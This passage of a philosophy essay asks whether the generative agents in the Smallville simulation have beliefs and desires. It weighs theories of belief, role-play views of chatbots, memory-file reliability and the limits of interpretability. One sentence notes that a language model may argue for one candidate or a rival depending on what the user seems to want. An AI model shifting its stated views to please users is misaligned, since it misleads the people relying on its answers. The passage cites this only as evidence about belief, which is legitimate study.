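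One agent's description included the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. The agent went around the town inviting the other agents, asked what they would like to do at the party, and used their suggestions.

*AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini 2025) argues that most theories of belief imply that such agents have beliefs and desires. It suggests that an agent believes p when its file contains a sentence that means p, and wants p when the file contains "You desire that p". Dispositionalists should agree, because these sentences give the agent the right dispositions to act. Followers of Dennett should too, because the goal of holding a party explains a long series of conversations that would otherwise have little in common. The agents also seem to meet Fodor's conditions, since their sentences can be true or false, affect what they do, and lead to roughly the actions that common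 sense would predict. The paper concludes that the agents have a language of thought, which is English.

Ramsey, Stich and Garon's objection is also easier to answer for the file than for the weights. If the file contains "the party starts at five", a researcher can test directly whether that line made a difference by deleting it, running the agent again from the same point and seeing whether the invitations change. The test may take several runs because the model chooses words partly at random.

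The sentence has no effect by itself, though. If two agents had identical files but different language models, one might put the starting time on its invitations while the other ignored it. In the caretaker robot, three short rules determined how the planner used list A. In Smallville, how an agent uses the sentence depends on both a program that people can read and model weights that they mostly can't.

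Another difficulty is that the program may fail to select a relevant memory. If it doesn't select "the café is closed on Mondays" when the agent plans Monday's breakfast, the agent may walk to the café and find it shut. The sentence was in the file, but it had no more effect on the plan than an entry in Otto's notebook has while the notebook is closed. People forget things too, and one could say that the agent had a dispositional belief that failed to become occurrent. But if this happened often, it would be more accurate to say that the agent had a record of the closing day than that it believed the café was closed.

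One objection to counting these as desires is that "You desire that p" looks like a stage direction. Murray Shanahan and colleagues suggested in 2023 that a chatbot is best understood as playing a character. On this view, the language model in Smallville writes what a character who wanted a party would do. Sutradhar and Roger's study gives some support to this, because the original model tended to go along with a false fact in its prompt while pointing out where the fact had come from. But an actor playing a host stops when the performance ends, whereas the Smallville agent does nothing except follow its file. If playing the character controls everything the agent does, it is hard to say what more wanting the party would require, unless it requires feelings.

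Some theories of belief require conscious experience. Schwitzgebel's stereotype of a believer includes experiences such as feeling surprised, so Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that on his view an agent without experiences could be at most a borderline case of a believer.

Goldstein and Levinstein are more cautious about language models without such a file. They think there is strong evidence that models represent the world, but that beliefs and desires also require stable dispositions to act. A model might argue for one candidate in one conversation and for a rival in the next, depending on what the user seems to want. They think the way models play games is suggestive but not conclusive evidence of real plans. Chalmers suggests that when a model's answer to a question changes with the wording, it may have no settled belief on that question, or only one that depends on the context. A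 memory file can make an agent more consistent, since the same goal goes back into the model every morning. That stability comes from the file and the program that manages it, so any desire for a party in Smallville would belong to the whole agent, not to GPT-3.5.

The file contains only a small part of what the agent relies on. It may include the time of the party and the names of the guests, but probably not that people rarely come to parties they haven't heard about, or that a party needs a place. The agent acts as if it believed these things too, and they come from the language model's weights. Deleting a line from the file won't show whether the agent relied on one of these unwritten assumptions. Researchers would have to look for it in the activations, and they don't yet have a reliable method for finding it there.
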